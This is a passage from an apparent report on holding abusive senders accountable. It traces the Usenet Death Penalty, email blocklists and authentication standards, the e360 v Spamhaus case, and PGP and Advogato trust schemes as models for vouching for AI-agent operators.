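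Volunteers used cancelbots, programs that sent a cancel for each message that matched a pattern or appeared on a list. By convention they gave an email address for complaints, and they also gave sites a way to opt out. Every Usenet message lists the servers it has passed through, and a server doesn't take a message that already lists its own name. Cancellers added an invented server called "cyberspam" to the server list on their cancels. An administrator who didn't want spam cancels could set "cyberspam" as one of the server's own names, and the server would then refuse the cancels.

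### The Usenet Death Penalty

Cancelling spam one message at a time did nothing about the provider whose customers kept sending it, so administrators could impose the Usenet Death Penalty on the provider itself. Under a passive penalty, sites refused every message from the provider. Skirvin explains that people widely accepted this as each site's own business. Under an active penalty, which was much more controversial, volunteers cancelled every message from the provider across the whole of Usenet, whether or not it was spam. The *Usenet Death Penalty* entry in an online dictionary of hacker slang adds a partial form, which covers only some newsgroups.

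An active penalty followed weeks of abuse. Volunteers warned the provider, then debated in public whether to go ahead. If they reached a consensus to proceed, the provider had a week to fix the problem before the cancels began. The cancels continued until the abuse stopped. Skirvin judged the tactic "more politically than technically effective" and said the threat alone was enough for most providers.

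Volunteers used the penalty, or threatened it, against a string of providers:

| Provider | The penalty | Bystanders | What the provider changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUNET | 1 to 6 August 1997 | Customers who had never sent spam | Refused posts from senders it could not identify |
| CompuServe | 18 to 19 November 1997 | Its other subscribers | Adopted anti-spam measures and a usage policy that covered spam |
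| VSNL and SILNET, in India | December 1999, for a short time | Every customer except one | Blocked the route that one user had exploited |
| Excite@Home | Due on 19 January 2000, called off the day before | None in the end, though about a million subscribers were at risk | Scanned customers' computers for openings that spammers used |
| blueyonder, in Britain | Due on 16 May 2002, called off | Subscribers, whom the provider itself cut off | Scanned its network for open news servers |
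| Google Groups | From October 2023, one server at a time | Ordinary users of the service | Stopped exchanging messages with Usenet altogether |

A loose coalition of system administrators began cancelling traffic from UUNET, which called itself the world's largest internet provider. Their spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, said they wanted to "mobilize the user base" and get users to demand better from their provider (CNN, *Spamming leads to UUNET 'death penalty'*, 1997). Brian Moore, who ran a British site's Usenet feed, had sent UUNET about 50 complaints in the previous week and received only form letters. One administrator's system had just handled a million messages in a day for the first time, of which 40 per cent were spam, 40 per cent were cancel messages and 20 per cent were legitimate. About half of the cancel messages were for spam from UUNET's dial-up lines.

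UUNET (1997) responded with a press release calling the action indiscriminate and, in its view, illegal. The company said that more than 99 per cent of its spam investigations involved a reseller, a smaller company that bought access from UUNET and sold it on. UUNET would help identify the spammer, and the reseller would then warn the customer and perhaps close the account. The volunteers were therefore putting pressure on a company two steps away from the spammers. They had little choice, because at that distance they could not easily tell the resellers apart, let alone the spammers.

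In the same release, UUNET announced new measures, including rejecting messages from senders whose identity it could not authenticate. Dial-up customers drew their internet addresses from a shared pool, so UUNET's news servers could not identify them. A covering letter told customers that individuals with single-user accounts would therefore lose the right to post there until the company had a way to check who they were. Businesses on one of its other services could still post. The volunteers lifted the penalty the next day.

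UUNET had answered complaints with form letters, but it stopped allowing anonymous posting within five days of the penalty. Its executives maintained that they had been planning to act against spammers anyway. That is possible, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the penalty had no effect.

The campaign against Excite@Home, which sold internet access over cable television lines, never reached the stage of cancelling posts. Its organiser was David Ritz, an internet user in Milwaukee. Badly configured software on home computers was letting spammers use @Home customers' addresses, and Ritz accused the company of ignoring complaints. The penalty would also have affected Rogers and Shaw, two Canadian cable companies that resold the @Home service. *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (Internet News, 2000) reported that Ritz conceded both were generally quick to deal with spam. *Usenet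 may block Excite at Home users* (Grice, 2000) reported that one million subscribers could lose the ability to post.

Within about a week, spam from @Home had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level by early estimates, according to The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000). The organisers withdrew the threat but promised to impose the penalty "without notice" if spam returned to its old levels within a month. They also thanked Rogers and Shaw.

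Two years later blueyonder, a British broadband service, solved the problem by stopping its own subscribers' messages from reaching other providers, six days before the deadline. For innocent subscribers, this had much the same effect as the penalty. The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002) reported that Ritz then lifted the sentence, on the ground that its purpose was remedy and not punishment, and put the company on 30 days' probation. At the time of the article, the company had not announced when its subscribers could post to the wider network again.

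### Why providers gave in and spammers carried on

A penalty hurt a provider in a way that it could not hurt a spammer, because a provider could not return under a new name the next week. UUNET, for example, had nearly 1,000 access points and a name that customers knew. A provider's customers could also leave. Scott Greczkowski, who ran a Connecticut user group for @Home subscribers, urged its 250 members to support the penalty against their own provider and to demand refunds if they lost full service. The penalty could work even if some large sites took no part. America Online and EarthLink ignored cancels, so their servers would have kept showing @Home's messages, but Internet News expected tens of thousands of other servers to delete them.

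Brown (1996), in *a public complaint against WorkGroup Solutions Inc*, told a mailing list that the penalties were extremely effective and seldom lasted more than 24 hours. He was an enthusiast who mentioned them in passing, but the later cases mostly support what he said as far as providers are concerned.

Skirvin recounts that the spammer Kevin Jay Lipsitz, who called himself "Krazy Kevin", lost his account at many providers and for a time moved on to the next one. After the UUNET and CompuServe penalties, Chris Lewis, the best known of the spam cancellers, and others turned to a moratorium on cancelling spam. In Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*, he complained of years of trench warfare with "no significant progress towards ending the war". He thought too many providers relied on volunteers to clean up after them. The cancellers had made it easy for providers to be careless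 by removing the worst of their spam before most of the world saw it.

Each penalty changed the provider it targeted, but the total amount of spam may have changed very little. The person behind the MJ Rathbun agent was in a position much more like the spammer's than UUNET's, because they had a throwaway account and were already switching between models from several companies. Pressure on those companies might make each of them more careful, but the operator could still have moved from one to another until all of them were more careful.

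### Who policed the volunteers

Dave Hayes, who represented a group called the Freedom Knights, told reporters that the UUNET penalty was the worst act of censorship the network had seen. The volunteers replied that they acted on the number of copies of a message, never on its content. That defence works for ordinary spam cancels but not for an active death penalty, which deleted messages because of where they came from, including unobjectionable ones.

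Bell (1998), in *Netcom faces Usenet Death Penalty*, offered a better defence. Bell worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and saw the penalty as "self-regulation at its best". Bell argued that no site had to honour the cancels, which were only advice from volunteers. Each administrator was responsible for weighing that advice, and one who followed it without thinking would arguably be negligent. But in the news report Bell was correcting, the internet engineer Paul Vixie had observed that most news administrators did not know what a cancel message was. If so, most sites were applying the penalty because their software did it by default. A shared ban list that platforms consult automatically could just as easily be described as voluntary, and would have the same problem.

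Nor did everyone who wielded a cancelbot answer for it. At one time most of the cancels came from a program named Cosmo Roadkill, whose operator never replied to complaints. Somebody's misconfigured cancelbot once deleted everything posted from netcom.com, a large provider, with no penalty in force. And those who wanted to silence people could forge cancels as easily as those who wanted to stop spam:

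- In December 1994 an unknown attacker cancelled every message in two newsgroups and then flooded them with thousands of others. Lewis wrote software to repair the damage, which became his cancelbot.
- After the US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, a user of Netcom set about deleting whole groups devoted to sex as "indecent filth". Netcom closed the account within hours, but he kept forging cancels from other machines for another couple of days.
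- Anonymous cancellers repeatedly deleted messages that quoted the Church of Scientology's secret scriptures. Skirvin reports that the evidence pointed to the church.

Attempts to put somebody in charge of cancels failed. David Stodolsky set up a mailing list to decide on them, but the rest of Usenet declined, in Skirvin's phrase, to make him its "Emperor". The volunteers who won trust did so by their conduct. One of the earliest, who was anonymous and went by Cancelmoose, announced each batch of cancels in public and answered criticism quickly, and nearly everyone in the newsgroups on network abuse came to support the work. Cosmo Roadkill's operator, also anonymous, had outraged people there by answering nobody. Users seem to have cared less about a canceller's legal name than about whether there was anyone to complain to.

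### How the threats lost their force

An active death penalty depended on servers obeying cancels, and abuse of cancels gave administrators a reason to ignore them. Some attackers forged cancels to discredit the practice, on the theory that "if one may cancel, all may cancel". When the organisers of the UUNET penalty announced that it was over, opponents cancelled the announcement. Templeton's *How to authenticate cancel messages today* describes sites that ignored every cancel, including valid ones, to protect themselves from forgeries. Others reposted cancelled messages, which added more traffic.

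The volunteers had a replacement for cancels called NoCeM, pronounced "no see 'em". A canceller would publish a list of messages not worth reading, and each server or reader could choose whether to hide them. Publishers signed their lists with PGP, an encryption program that also produces digital signatures, so readers could check who had published them. This met most of the objections to cancels, because nobody could forge another person's list and nobody had to follow one. Email blocklists and the server blocks of today's federated social networks work similarly. But a list that each reader may ignore is a weaker threat to a provider than deletion everywhere.

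Access to Usenet was also losing value, and a ban does not threaten a provider that is willing to drop the service anyway. Sinatra (2012), in *uunet ends newsfeed/newsreader in US*, recalled that Berkeley's teaching still depended on the university's news service when he began running it in the late 1990s. He wrote this the day before UUNET, by then part of Verizon, permanently shut down its American Usenet service. AT&T had already cut off its customers, following Time Warner and Comcast (TweakTown, *AT&T cuts off Usenet in the US*).

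FidoNet's power over its members weakened for the same reason. Its policy stayed in force, but a sysop who lost their entry in 1989 had few other cheap ways to write to someone on another continent. Ten years later, any internet provider could sell them one.

Google Groups, a website through which people could read and post to Usenet, was the last big case. *Google Groups may finally get (effectively) depeered from Usenet* (2023), by the operator of a small news server, says that Google had ignored complaints for years. People had occasionally called for a death penalty, but there was too little spam for many to bother. In October 2023 a flood of Thai-language spam hit several groups, including the one where administrators discuss spam. The server's operator blocked everything from Google and found that, in one day, 33,779 of the 50,634 messages offered by other servers came from Google Groups.

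Several administrators said they were doing the same on their own servers. In December Google announced it would end support for Usenet. UUNET had reformed within a week in 1997 to keep its customers' messages moving. Google had far more money and engineers and could presumably have dealt with the spam, but it left because Usenet was worth so little to it.

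## What have blocklists and sender reputation achieved in email?

Email, like Usenet, lets strangers send messages. Any mail server can offer a message to any other, and the receiving server has to decide quickly whether to accept it. It can check whether the sending machine is on a published blocklist, whether the domain (the part of the address after the @) authorised the message, and how recipients reacted to that domain's earlier mail. A server can refuse mail only for its own users, so a refusal is much closer to Usenet's passive penalty than to the active one, which deleted a provider's messages everywhere.

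### How a server looks up a stranger

Suppose a machine at the internet address 192.0.2.5 connects and offers a message. The receiving server consults a blocklist through the DNS, the directory that computers normally use to turn names like example.com into addresses:

1. The server reverses the four parts of the address to get 5.2.0.192. It does this because DNS names put the most general part last, while internet addresses put it first.
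2. It adds the blocklist's own domain and looks up the result, for example 5.2.0.192.blocklist.example.
3. If the directory has no entry under that name, the address is not on the list. If there is an entry, the answer is usually 127.0.0.2, which is a code for "listed" and not the address of a mail server.
4. The server can also look up a text entry under the same name, which gives the reason for the listing, and can quote it when refusing the message.

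*DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) sets out these conventions. Some publishers also use other codes. Spamhaus, a non-profit that publishes the most widely used lists, returns 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware. The receiving server can check a list before the text of the message arrives, so it can reject a known spammer without reading anyone's mail. FidoNet's sysops, who answered for what their users wrote, could not do this.

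Blocklist publishers find spammers mostly through spamtraps, according to *HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 29 publishers. A spamtrap is an unused email address planted where address-harvesting programs will find it but ordinary people shouldn't. Anyone who writes to it is probably sending bulk mail to people who never asked for it. Some publishers also filter mail for customers or take reports from partner organisations.

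To find out who uses blocklists, Li and colleagues examined 190 million bounce messages that the Chinese email company Coremail received between June 2022 and September 2023. Servers for 307,244 domains gave a blocklist as the reason for refusing mail. More than 90 per cent of these domains used Spamhaus, and about 95 per cent used lists from only one publisher. The true number of domains using blocklists must be higher, since some servers don't give a reason for refusing mail.

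### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

A blocklist lookup checks the connecting machine. It doesn't show whether a message from billing@bank.example came from the bank, because email's original design lets a sender write any address in the From line. Three later standards address this problem.

**SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the connecting machine against the list for the domain in the return address, which most readers never see. A pass proves that this domain authorised the machine, but it doesn't verify the address in the From line, which can be different. The list can also be very long. Li and colleagues counted more than 300,000 addresses in gmail.com's list.

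**DKIM** uses the kind of digital signature described earlier for agents. A domain's server signs the message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key from the DNS. If the check passes, someone with that domain's key signed the message and nobody has since altered the signed parts. But any domain can sign, including one unrelated to the address in the From line.

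**DMARC** ties these checks to the address the reader sees. A message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. In a published policy, the domain's owner asks receivers to handle failing messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

Suppose a fraudster sends a message "from" bank.example using their own domain, fraud.example. The message can pass SPF and DKIM for fraud.example, but that domain doesn't match the one in the From line, so the message fails DMARC. If the fraudster instead registers bank-alerts.example, sets up all three standards correctly and sends from it, the message passes all three. The receiver then knows which domain sent the message, but not who owns the domain or whether they are honest.

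Authentication is still useful because it gives receivers a domain to hold responsible. Without it, a receiver that blamed the domain in the From line would often blame the victim of a forgery. The same limit will apply to agents that sign their requests.

### From addresses to networks to domains

IRTF's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2005), a draft of the later standard, reports that blocklists originally listed only internet addresses and that a few had begun to list domains. Blocking by address made sense when nothing else about a message was reliable. But Li and colleagues estimate that a spammer can rent a new address for less than a cent, so the cost of a new identity is close to zero in the earlier model of the operator's choice.

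Several websites can also share one address. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared several public blocklists with records of which websites share addresses, and found that almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain. Blocking any of the others, roughly half of the list, also blocked at least one other domain.

One response was to hold the whole network responsible. The publisher Uceprotect has one list for single addresses, a second for blocks of addresses and a third for autonomous systems, which are networks under one management, often an entire internet provider. The theory is the same as for the Usenet Death Penalty, except that mail is bounced instead of posts being deleted.

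This probably puts little pressure on anyone now. Only 3,304 of the domains in Li and colleagues' data, about 1 per cent, used Uceprotect's lists. The Usenet penalty worked because a large part of the network obeyed it, but a provider can probably tolerate being refused by 1 per cent of servers. Its customers still suffer, although they may have done nothing wrong and can only switch providers or ask theirs to act.

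Authentication made it practical to hold the domain responsible for mail instead of the IP address. For example, a sender who wants Yahoo's reports of complaints must enrol the domain that signs its mail (Yahoo), and Resend's *Deliverability guides* note that Yahoo no longer offers these reports by IP address or address range. A domain costs more than an IP address, though often only a few dollars. Its owner may also have built a business on the name, and keeps it when changing providers.

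Owners can now lose a domain itself because of its bad reputation. Li and colleagues followed 219,961 domains that were new on one day in June 2024. Within a month 7,019 of them, about 3 per cent, were on a blocklist, and 398 of those no longer worked because the registry, the company that runs a domain ending such as .xyz or .store, had put them on hold. Four registries were responsible for nearly all of these holds. Under 11 of their endings, more than half of the blocklisted domains stopped working, in some cases within about a day. Putting a domain on hold for spam also takes down any website at that name.

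### How accurate the lists are

Early studies of how many spam sources blocklists cover had mixed results. *Novel Mechanism to Defend DDoS Attacks Caused by Spam* (2010) summarises one study in which 80 per cent of spam sources appeared on at least one of seven popular lists, and another that found lists remarkably ineffective against the machines that relay spam. Both studies are too old to show how well today's lists work.

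Two newer studies tested other kinds of list, so their figures apply to email only loosely. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) compared free lists of hostile addresses with attacks on two large networks and a set of company servers. The leading lists caught about half of the attackers who were scanning for weaknesses. Different lists had few entries in common, yet combining them raised coverage only slightly. The lists had few false positives, and the paper concludes that their publishers would rather miss an attacker than list a harmless machine.

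*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) examined three free lists of dangerous domains, using a week of lookups (over 890 million packets) from a research and education network in June 2025. Each list is presented as covering only threats, but two of them had no entry in common among the domains that people on the network looked up. APNIC's *DNS blocking in practice* (2026), a summary of the same work, attributes such differences partly or entirely to the curators' methods. A listing therefore means that a sender met one curator's criteria, and another careful curator may never have noticed that sender.

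Blocklist publishers list spamming servers quickly. When Li and colleagues made their own test servers behave like spammers, 14 publishers listed them, the fastest within three minutes and the slowest within a day.

Blocklists also list many legitimate servers. The same researchers collected the addresses of 50,987 outgoing mail servers that belonged to popular websites and email companies, and checked them against the lists every 12 hours for two months. About 77 per cent appeared on at least one list, and 17 per cent on a Spamhaus list. The servers included some of Gmail's, Hotmail's and Yahoo's. These listings were not necessarily mistakes, because spammers do open accounts at Gmail. But anyone who refused mail from one of those servers also refused mail from its honest users.

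Some listings are wrong. Many traps use misspelled versions of popular domains, so a person who mistypes a friend's address can accidentally write to one. Coremail's customers tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus's traps in 15 months. Li and colleagues also showed that a malicious outsider could get an innocent server listed by any of 14 publishers. Five of the 14 had acknowledged the problem by the time the paper appeared. One promised a fix, and two others said defences would be hard to afford.

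### Getting off a list, and running a small server

Most publishers remove entries automatically, usually after 3 to 30 days in Li and colleagues' tests, though repeat offenders can wait longer. A server's owner can often ask for early removal by proving ownership and explaining what went wrong, but some publishers make this difficult. Three charge fees of up to $500. Another requires the server to be absent from 14 other lists first, and another accepts requests only from the listed machine itself, which shuts out small businesses that rent space on a shared mail server. Charging for removal also gives publishers an incentive to list more machines.

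When a blocklist lists one of its servers, a large email company can send through the others, but somebody who runs a single server for a family or a club cannot. A server on a home connection will often be listed before it has sent any mail, because Spamhaus keeps a separate list of addresses that internet providers assign to their customers and do not intend for sending mail. Being on this list doesn't mean the owner has done anything wrong, but a receiver that uses it may still reject their mail.

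The administrator must also set up authentication, encryption and DNS records that match the server's name to its address. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that senders who share an address share its reputation, and that when an address reaches its sending quota, every domain that uses it has to stop sending. New senders should start with a low volume and raise it slowly, which closely resembles what Friedman and Resnick called paying your dues.

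Forwarding causes particular trouble because the original domain usually hasn't authorised the forwarding server, so SPF fails. DKIM fails too if the server has altered the signed parts of the message. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced that Microsoft was tightening its rules in 2025. Under the announcement, a customer who had used the same personal address for over 20 years, and had its mail forwarded to Outlook, complained that a message needed to open an event-ticket account had never arrived. The customer was guessing at the cause, and one complaint shows little about how often this happens.

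Blocklists can also cause trouble for the administrators who consult them. Spamhaus told people who ran mail servers on Oracle's network and used its free lookup service to change their settings by 15 April 2026 or risk having some or all of their mail blocked. Spamhaus' *Your email has bounced back from the recipient* explains that this can happen when a server misreads the code for "you may not use this service" as "listed" and so treats every sender as a spammer.

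### A lawsuit over a listing

David Linhardt ran e360 Insight, an Illinois company that sent marketing email for other businesses. Spamhaus put e360 on its list of known spammers, and in 2006 e360 sued for defamation and for interference with its existing contracts and future business. Spamhaus first contested the case, then withdrew its answer, told the court it would not defend itself, and lost by default. The judge relied on an affidavit from Linhardt and awarded e360 $11,715,000. According to Justia's *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, $2,465,000 of that was for three clients who had cancelled and $9,250,000 was for business Linhardt had hoped to win.

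Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007) records that the appeal court let the default judgment stand but threw out the injunction and the damages, because Linhardt's word alone could not support the sum.

e360 now only had to show a reasonable estimate of its losses. Instead it missed deadlines, and then named 16 new witnesses so late that the judge refused to hear them. Linhardt's estimate went up to $135 million, down to $122 million and finally to $30 million in closing argument. In 2010 the judge awarded $27,002, made up of one month's payments from the three lost clients and a dollar for each of the other two claims. On appeal, Judge Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, found even this too generous, because the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had never shown how much of it would have been profit. The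 final award was $3. His colleague Richard Posner had told e360's lawyer at the hearing that the case was "totally irresponsible litigation", as Balasubramani, in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*, reports.

Spamhaus (2011) announced a victory, which was a financial one that left the main legal question open. Because Spamhaus had defaulted, no court decided whether publishing the list was lawful or whether e360 belonged on it. The case also shows that a listing can hurt a company with a name and customers. The trial judge found that the listing had lost e360 all three of its clients, who together had been paying about $27,000 a month.

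Hamilton also observed that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email" and only supplied a list that providers chose to use. He said this to explain why its staff would not have known whose mail had bounced, not to rule on whether it excused Spamhaus. But it is the standard defence of blocklists, and it resembles what Usenet's volunteers said about their cancels. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) sets out guidelines for both publishers and users of blocklists. The email company Egressif quotes its core advice to administrators, that "responsibility for filter decisions remains ultimately with you". Egressif adds that a listing should count as one factor in a score, not decide the matter by itself.

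Many email services refuse nearly all mail from a blocklisted server. Li and colleagues had Spamhaus list one of their servers, then wrote from it to accounts at 15 popular email services. Seven refused more than 99 per cent of the messages. The researchers suggest that some blocklist publishers see themselves as only supplying information and hold the email services responsible for refusals, while most email services lack the means to compile their own lists. Receivers should remain free to refuse mail, but a wrongly listed sender can find that neither the publisher nor the receiver accepts responsibility.

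### The mailbox providers as judges

A company with hundreds of millions of mailboxes doesn't have to rely on traps, because its users press a button to report spam. Gmail can compare the complaints about a domain with the amount of mail it sends, which no outside publisher can do. Since 2024 the largest providers have turned such knowledge into rules:

| | Google (Gmail) | Yahoo | Microsoft (Outlook.com) |
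|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who is a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day to personal accounts | No published number | More than 5,000 messages a day |
| Authentication for bulk senders | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Close to Google's | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1% advised, never 0.3% | Below 0.3% | Not part of the rule |

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* gives the details for Gmail. Google adds up all mail from the same main domain, so a company can't stay under 5,000 by splitting its mail between subdomains. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Marketing messages must let people unsubscribe with one click. Google began to enforce the rules more strictly in November 2025, and messages that break them may now bounce.

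The complaint rate works differently from the authentication rules. A sender's messages become more likely to land in the spam folder as the rate rises, but Google does not automatically reject them at 0.3 per cent. Above that level, Google stops helping with delivery problems until the rate has been below it for seven consecutive days. For a shop that writes to 10,000 Gmail users, 0.1 per cent is 10 complaints and 0.3 per cent is 30. Google's guidelines ask small senders to stay under 0.3 per cent too, and a club that writes to 200 members would exceed that limit with one complaint.

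Yahoo still refused to publish a numerical threshold for bulk senders when Egressif checked its rules in June 2026. Mailgun quotes Yahoo's Marcel Becker as advising any organisation that regularly sends mass mail to consider itself a bulk sender. Usenet's spam cancellers had faced the same choice between a clear limit and one that is hard to game.

Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, offending mail goes to the junk folder first and may be rejected later. Both SPF and DKIM must pass, according to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, although DMARC requires only one. This requirement can affect legitimate senders. In *Failed to send emails to outlook/hotmail recipients, returns error 550 5.7.515*, kho_dxc (2026) described a public service that sends 20,000 to 25,000 notices a day, many of which had begun to bounce. The notices passed SPF and DMARC but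 failed DKIM.

Google also says in its guidelines that companies sending email for others are responsible for their clients' practices and should immediately remove clients who send spam. Sending mail for a client is therefore much like vouching for it, because the company's own reputation suffers if it keeps bad clients.

Senders whose mail is blocked have few ways to appeal. Google does not accept requests from email companies to be added to a list of approved senders. As its FAQ is worded, only bulk senders who meet every requirement can ask for help with blocked mail, so someone who sends ten messages a day cannot. Microsoft has told senders that a problem may cause it to temporarily reject mail from certain addresses more often, and has asked those affected to keep filing tickets.

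### What made senders comply

Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* credits an earlier, looser requirement for some form of authentication with a 75 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages. After the 2024 rules, unauthenticated messages fell by 65 per cent, or 265 billion over the year, and 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practice, according to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

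These are large changes, but they measure compliance with Google's own rules, not how much less spam or fraud people received. A spammer who sets up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for a new domain counts as authenticated and can keep sending spam. By itself, authentication only made it harder to forge somebody else's domain and gave receivers something more stable than an address to judge.

Reputation separated good domains from bad ones. It clearly hurts a business like e360, and it forces new senders to increase their volume slowly. It has much less effect on a spammer who uses a domain for a day and throws it away. Registries that suspend such domains may shorten their life, but the owner can register another.

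Market power best explains why so many senders adopted SPF, DKIM and DMARC in early 2024, when the standards had all been available for years. Valimail observed 2.5 million domains adding authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of that year, as Google's and Yahoo's rules came into force. Valimail has an interest in the subject, and some of those domains would have added the records anyway, but no other event that winter explains the timing nearly as well. A company can ignore a list that 1 per cent of servers consult, but it can't ignore Gmail, and Google could set its terms without anyone else's agreement.

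GitHub may hold a similar position over agents that write code, because an operator who wants to contribute to open-source projects can hardly avoid it. It could require every operator to have a stable identity or a voucher, without waiting for other platforms to join a shared list. No single site has that kind of power over an operator whose agents post on dozens of small sites.

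## Can people vouch for strangers across communities?

Small sites can't dictate terms as Gmail can, but they might rely on people who already know a newcomer. If a member of one community vouched for someone, another community could accept the recommendation without a central office checking anybody. The best-known attempt at this began in the early 1990s with PGP, the encryption program that Usenet's volunteers used to sign their lists.

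### What a PGP signature certifies

To write to Carol privately, Alice needs Carol's public key. Anyone can publish a key under Carol's name, so Alice needs a reason to believe that the key she finds is Carol's. In PGP's "web of trust", people who know Carol, or who have met her and looked at her passport, sign her key with their own. Alice's software then looks for signatures by people she trusts to check keys.

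Alice tells the software whether she trusts each signer fully or marginally. GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, accepts a key by default if it carries one signature from somebody she fully trusts or three from people she trusts marginally. Suppose she trusts Bob fully, and Dan, Erin and Frank marginally. GnuPG would accept Carol's key if Bob signed it, or if Dan, Erin and Frank all signed it. The signers' own keys have to pass the same test, and the chain back to Alice's key can be at most five steps long.

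If the test succeeds, Alice knows that the key belongs to Carol. The test doesn't show whether Carol is honest or checks other people's keys carefully, and GnuPG ignores Carol's signatures on other keys until Alice tells it to trust them. If Carol turns out to be a swindler, Bob's signature was still correct. A platform that receives a request from an agent wants to know who the operator is and whether the operator behaves reasonably, but PGP signatures help only with identity.

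Debian is a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system. People who want to become Debian developers need existing developers to sign their keys. Separately, they need a developer to recommend them, and the project then examines their skills and their understanding of its rules.

### Why the public stayed out

At the end of 2009, the public key servers, which store and hand out PGP keys, held roughly 2.7 million keys. Only about 45,000 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, belonged to the largest cluster in which a chain of signatures connected every key to every other. Two people picked at random would almost never have had such a chain between them. *Communication and Hostile AIs* (2026) says the web of trust failed because it was too hard for most users. They had to look after a private key for years and meet people in person to exchange signatures, and few had correspondents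 who would notice the difference.

In June 2019 somebody attached roughly 150,000 signatures to Robert J. Hansen's key and did much the same to Daniel Kahn Gillmor's. Both men worked on PGP software. The key servers accepted signatures from anyone and never deleted anything, because their designers wanted to stop governments from removing keys. Downloading one of the flooded keys could make GnuPG stop working. GnuPG's developers then made the program ignore other people's signatures from key servers by default, and a newer server, keys.openpgp.org, didn't pass them on at all. These changes stopped the flooding but also made it much harder for the public to download the web of trust.

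Debian's web of trust survived because its members had a use for it. Developers need a key that the project recognises to upload software, and they can sign each other's keys when they meet at conferences. Debian also keeps its own list of members' keys and can remove one, so the best surviving example of a decentralised web of trust has an organisation that decides who is in it.

### Limiting the damage of one bad vouch

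A community that accepts vouches from strangers needs a rule, which computer scientists call a trust metric, for turning many vouches into a decision about one person. The simplest trust metric accepts anyone connected by a chain of vouches to a trusted starting account, the seed. Levien (2004) points out in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* that it is also the weakest. An attacker who gets one vouch from anyone already accepted can then vouch for any number of false accounts.

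A community could demand several independent chains, but Douceur's argument about colluding vouchers suggests that this helps only up to a point. If the rule accepts a real person who has three vouchers, an attacker who takes over those three accounts can use them to vouch for any number of false accounts, and a rule that judges each account separately has to accept them all. An attacker who can only fool people, not take over their accounts, has to invent the three vouchers too, which takes about nine mistaken vouches. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had already worked out the best that a trust metric could do and presented a practical one that achieved it.

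Levien's way around the limit was to judge the whole group at once and ration the trust. The rule ran on Advogato, a website for free software developers that Levien opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used the certificates to decide who could post articles. For each level, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Every account gets a capacity that depends on its distance from the seed. According to Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, the seed had 800, accounts one or two steps away had 200, and accounts three steps away had 50.
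2. Trust flows outwards from the seed. Each account that it reaches uses one unit to admit itself.
3. The account can pass the rest of its capacity on to the people it has certified.
4. The software routes the units so as to admit as many accounts as possible. An account that no unit reaches stays out.

Suppose an honest member three steps from the seed certifies an attacker by mistake. This member can pass on at most 49 units, so at most 49 false accounts get in, even if the attacker has created a million. In general, if *C* is the set of honest members who have certified any of the attacker's accounts, and member *x* has capacity *c*ₓ, then

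false accounts admitted ≤ the sum of (*c*ₓ − 1) over all *x* in *C*

Because of the cap, units that go to false accounts can't go to honest ones, so a new certificate in one place can make somebody else lose their membership.

Ruderman found a flaw in the guarantee: capacity depends on distance from the seed, and an attacker can shorten that distance. Suppose the attacker fools 400 fringe members with a capacity of 1 each and one central member with a capacity of 400. Under the formula, at most 399 false accounts should get in. But the central member certifies one of the attacker's accounts, which then certifies all 400 fringe members. They are now two steps from a central member, and in Ruderman's example their capacity rises to 25. The formula now allows 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999 false accounts. A real attack would probably admit far fewer, because units still have to reach the fringe members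 before they can pass any on. In the comments under Ruderman's post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a reader first defended Levien's proof and then conceded the point.

The members were a bigger weakness than the mathematics. Somebody registered an account as "rms", the name programmers use for Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified the fake account as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site. One of them had been fairly sure it wasn't Stallman but certified it anyway, because Stallman deserved the credit. The account's owner could then have certified anybody. Ruderman also noticed that members felt pressure to overrate their friends. The site had a feature that used certificates to choose which diaries to show people, which gave members a reason to certify entertaining writers.

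Levien nevertheless reported very little spam or trolling among more than 1,000 active members. *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, his later chapter on the site, concludes that the metrics met their goals but adds that a metric's assumptions have to match how people use the site. Advogato's good record is fairly weak evidence, since an attacker had little to gain there beyond the ability to post articles. The site's rationing would still suit a scheme for AI agents, because limiting how many operators each voucher may vouch for needs no mathematics.

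Levien disagreed with people who argued that attacks on weak trust metrics showed the internet needs a central identity service. But somebody has to choose the seed, the accounts that are trusted from the start. Ruderman explains that without a seed, an attacker could copy every account and certificate, and no rule could tell the copy from the original. Advogato's code specified the seed, and few users seem to have objected. Agreeing on a seed for the whole internet would be much harder.

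### Vouch

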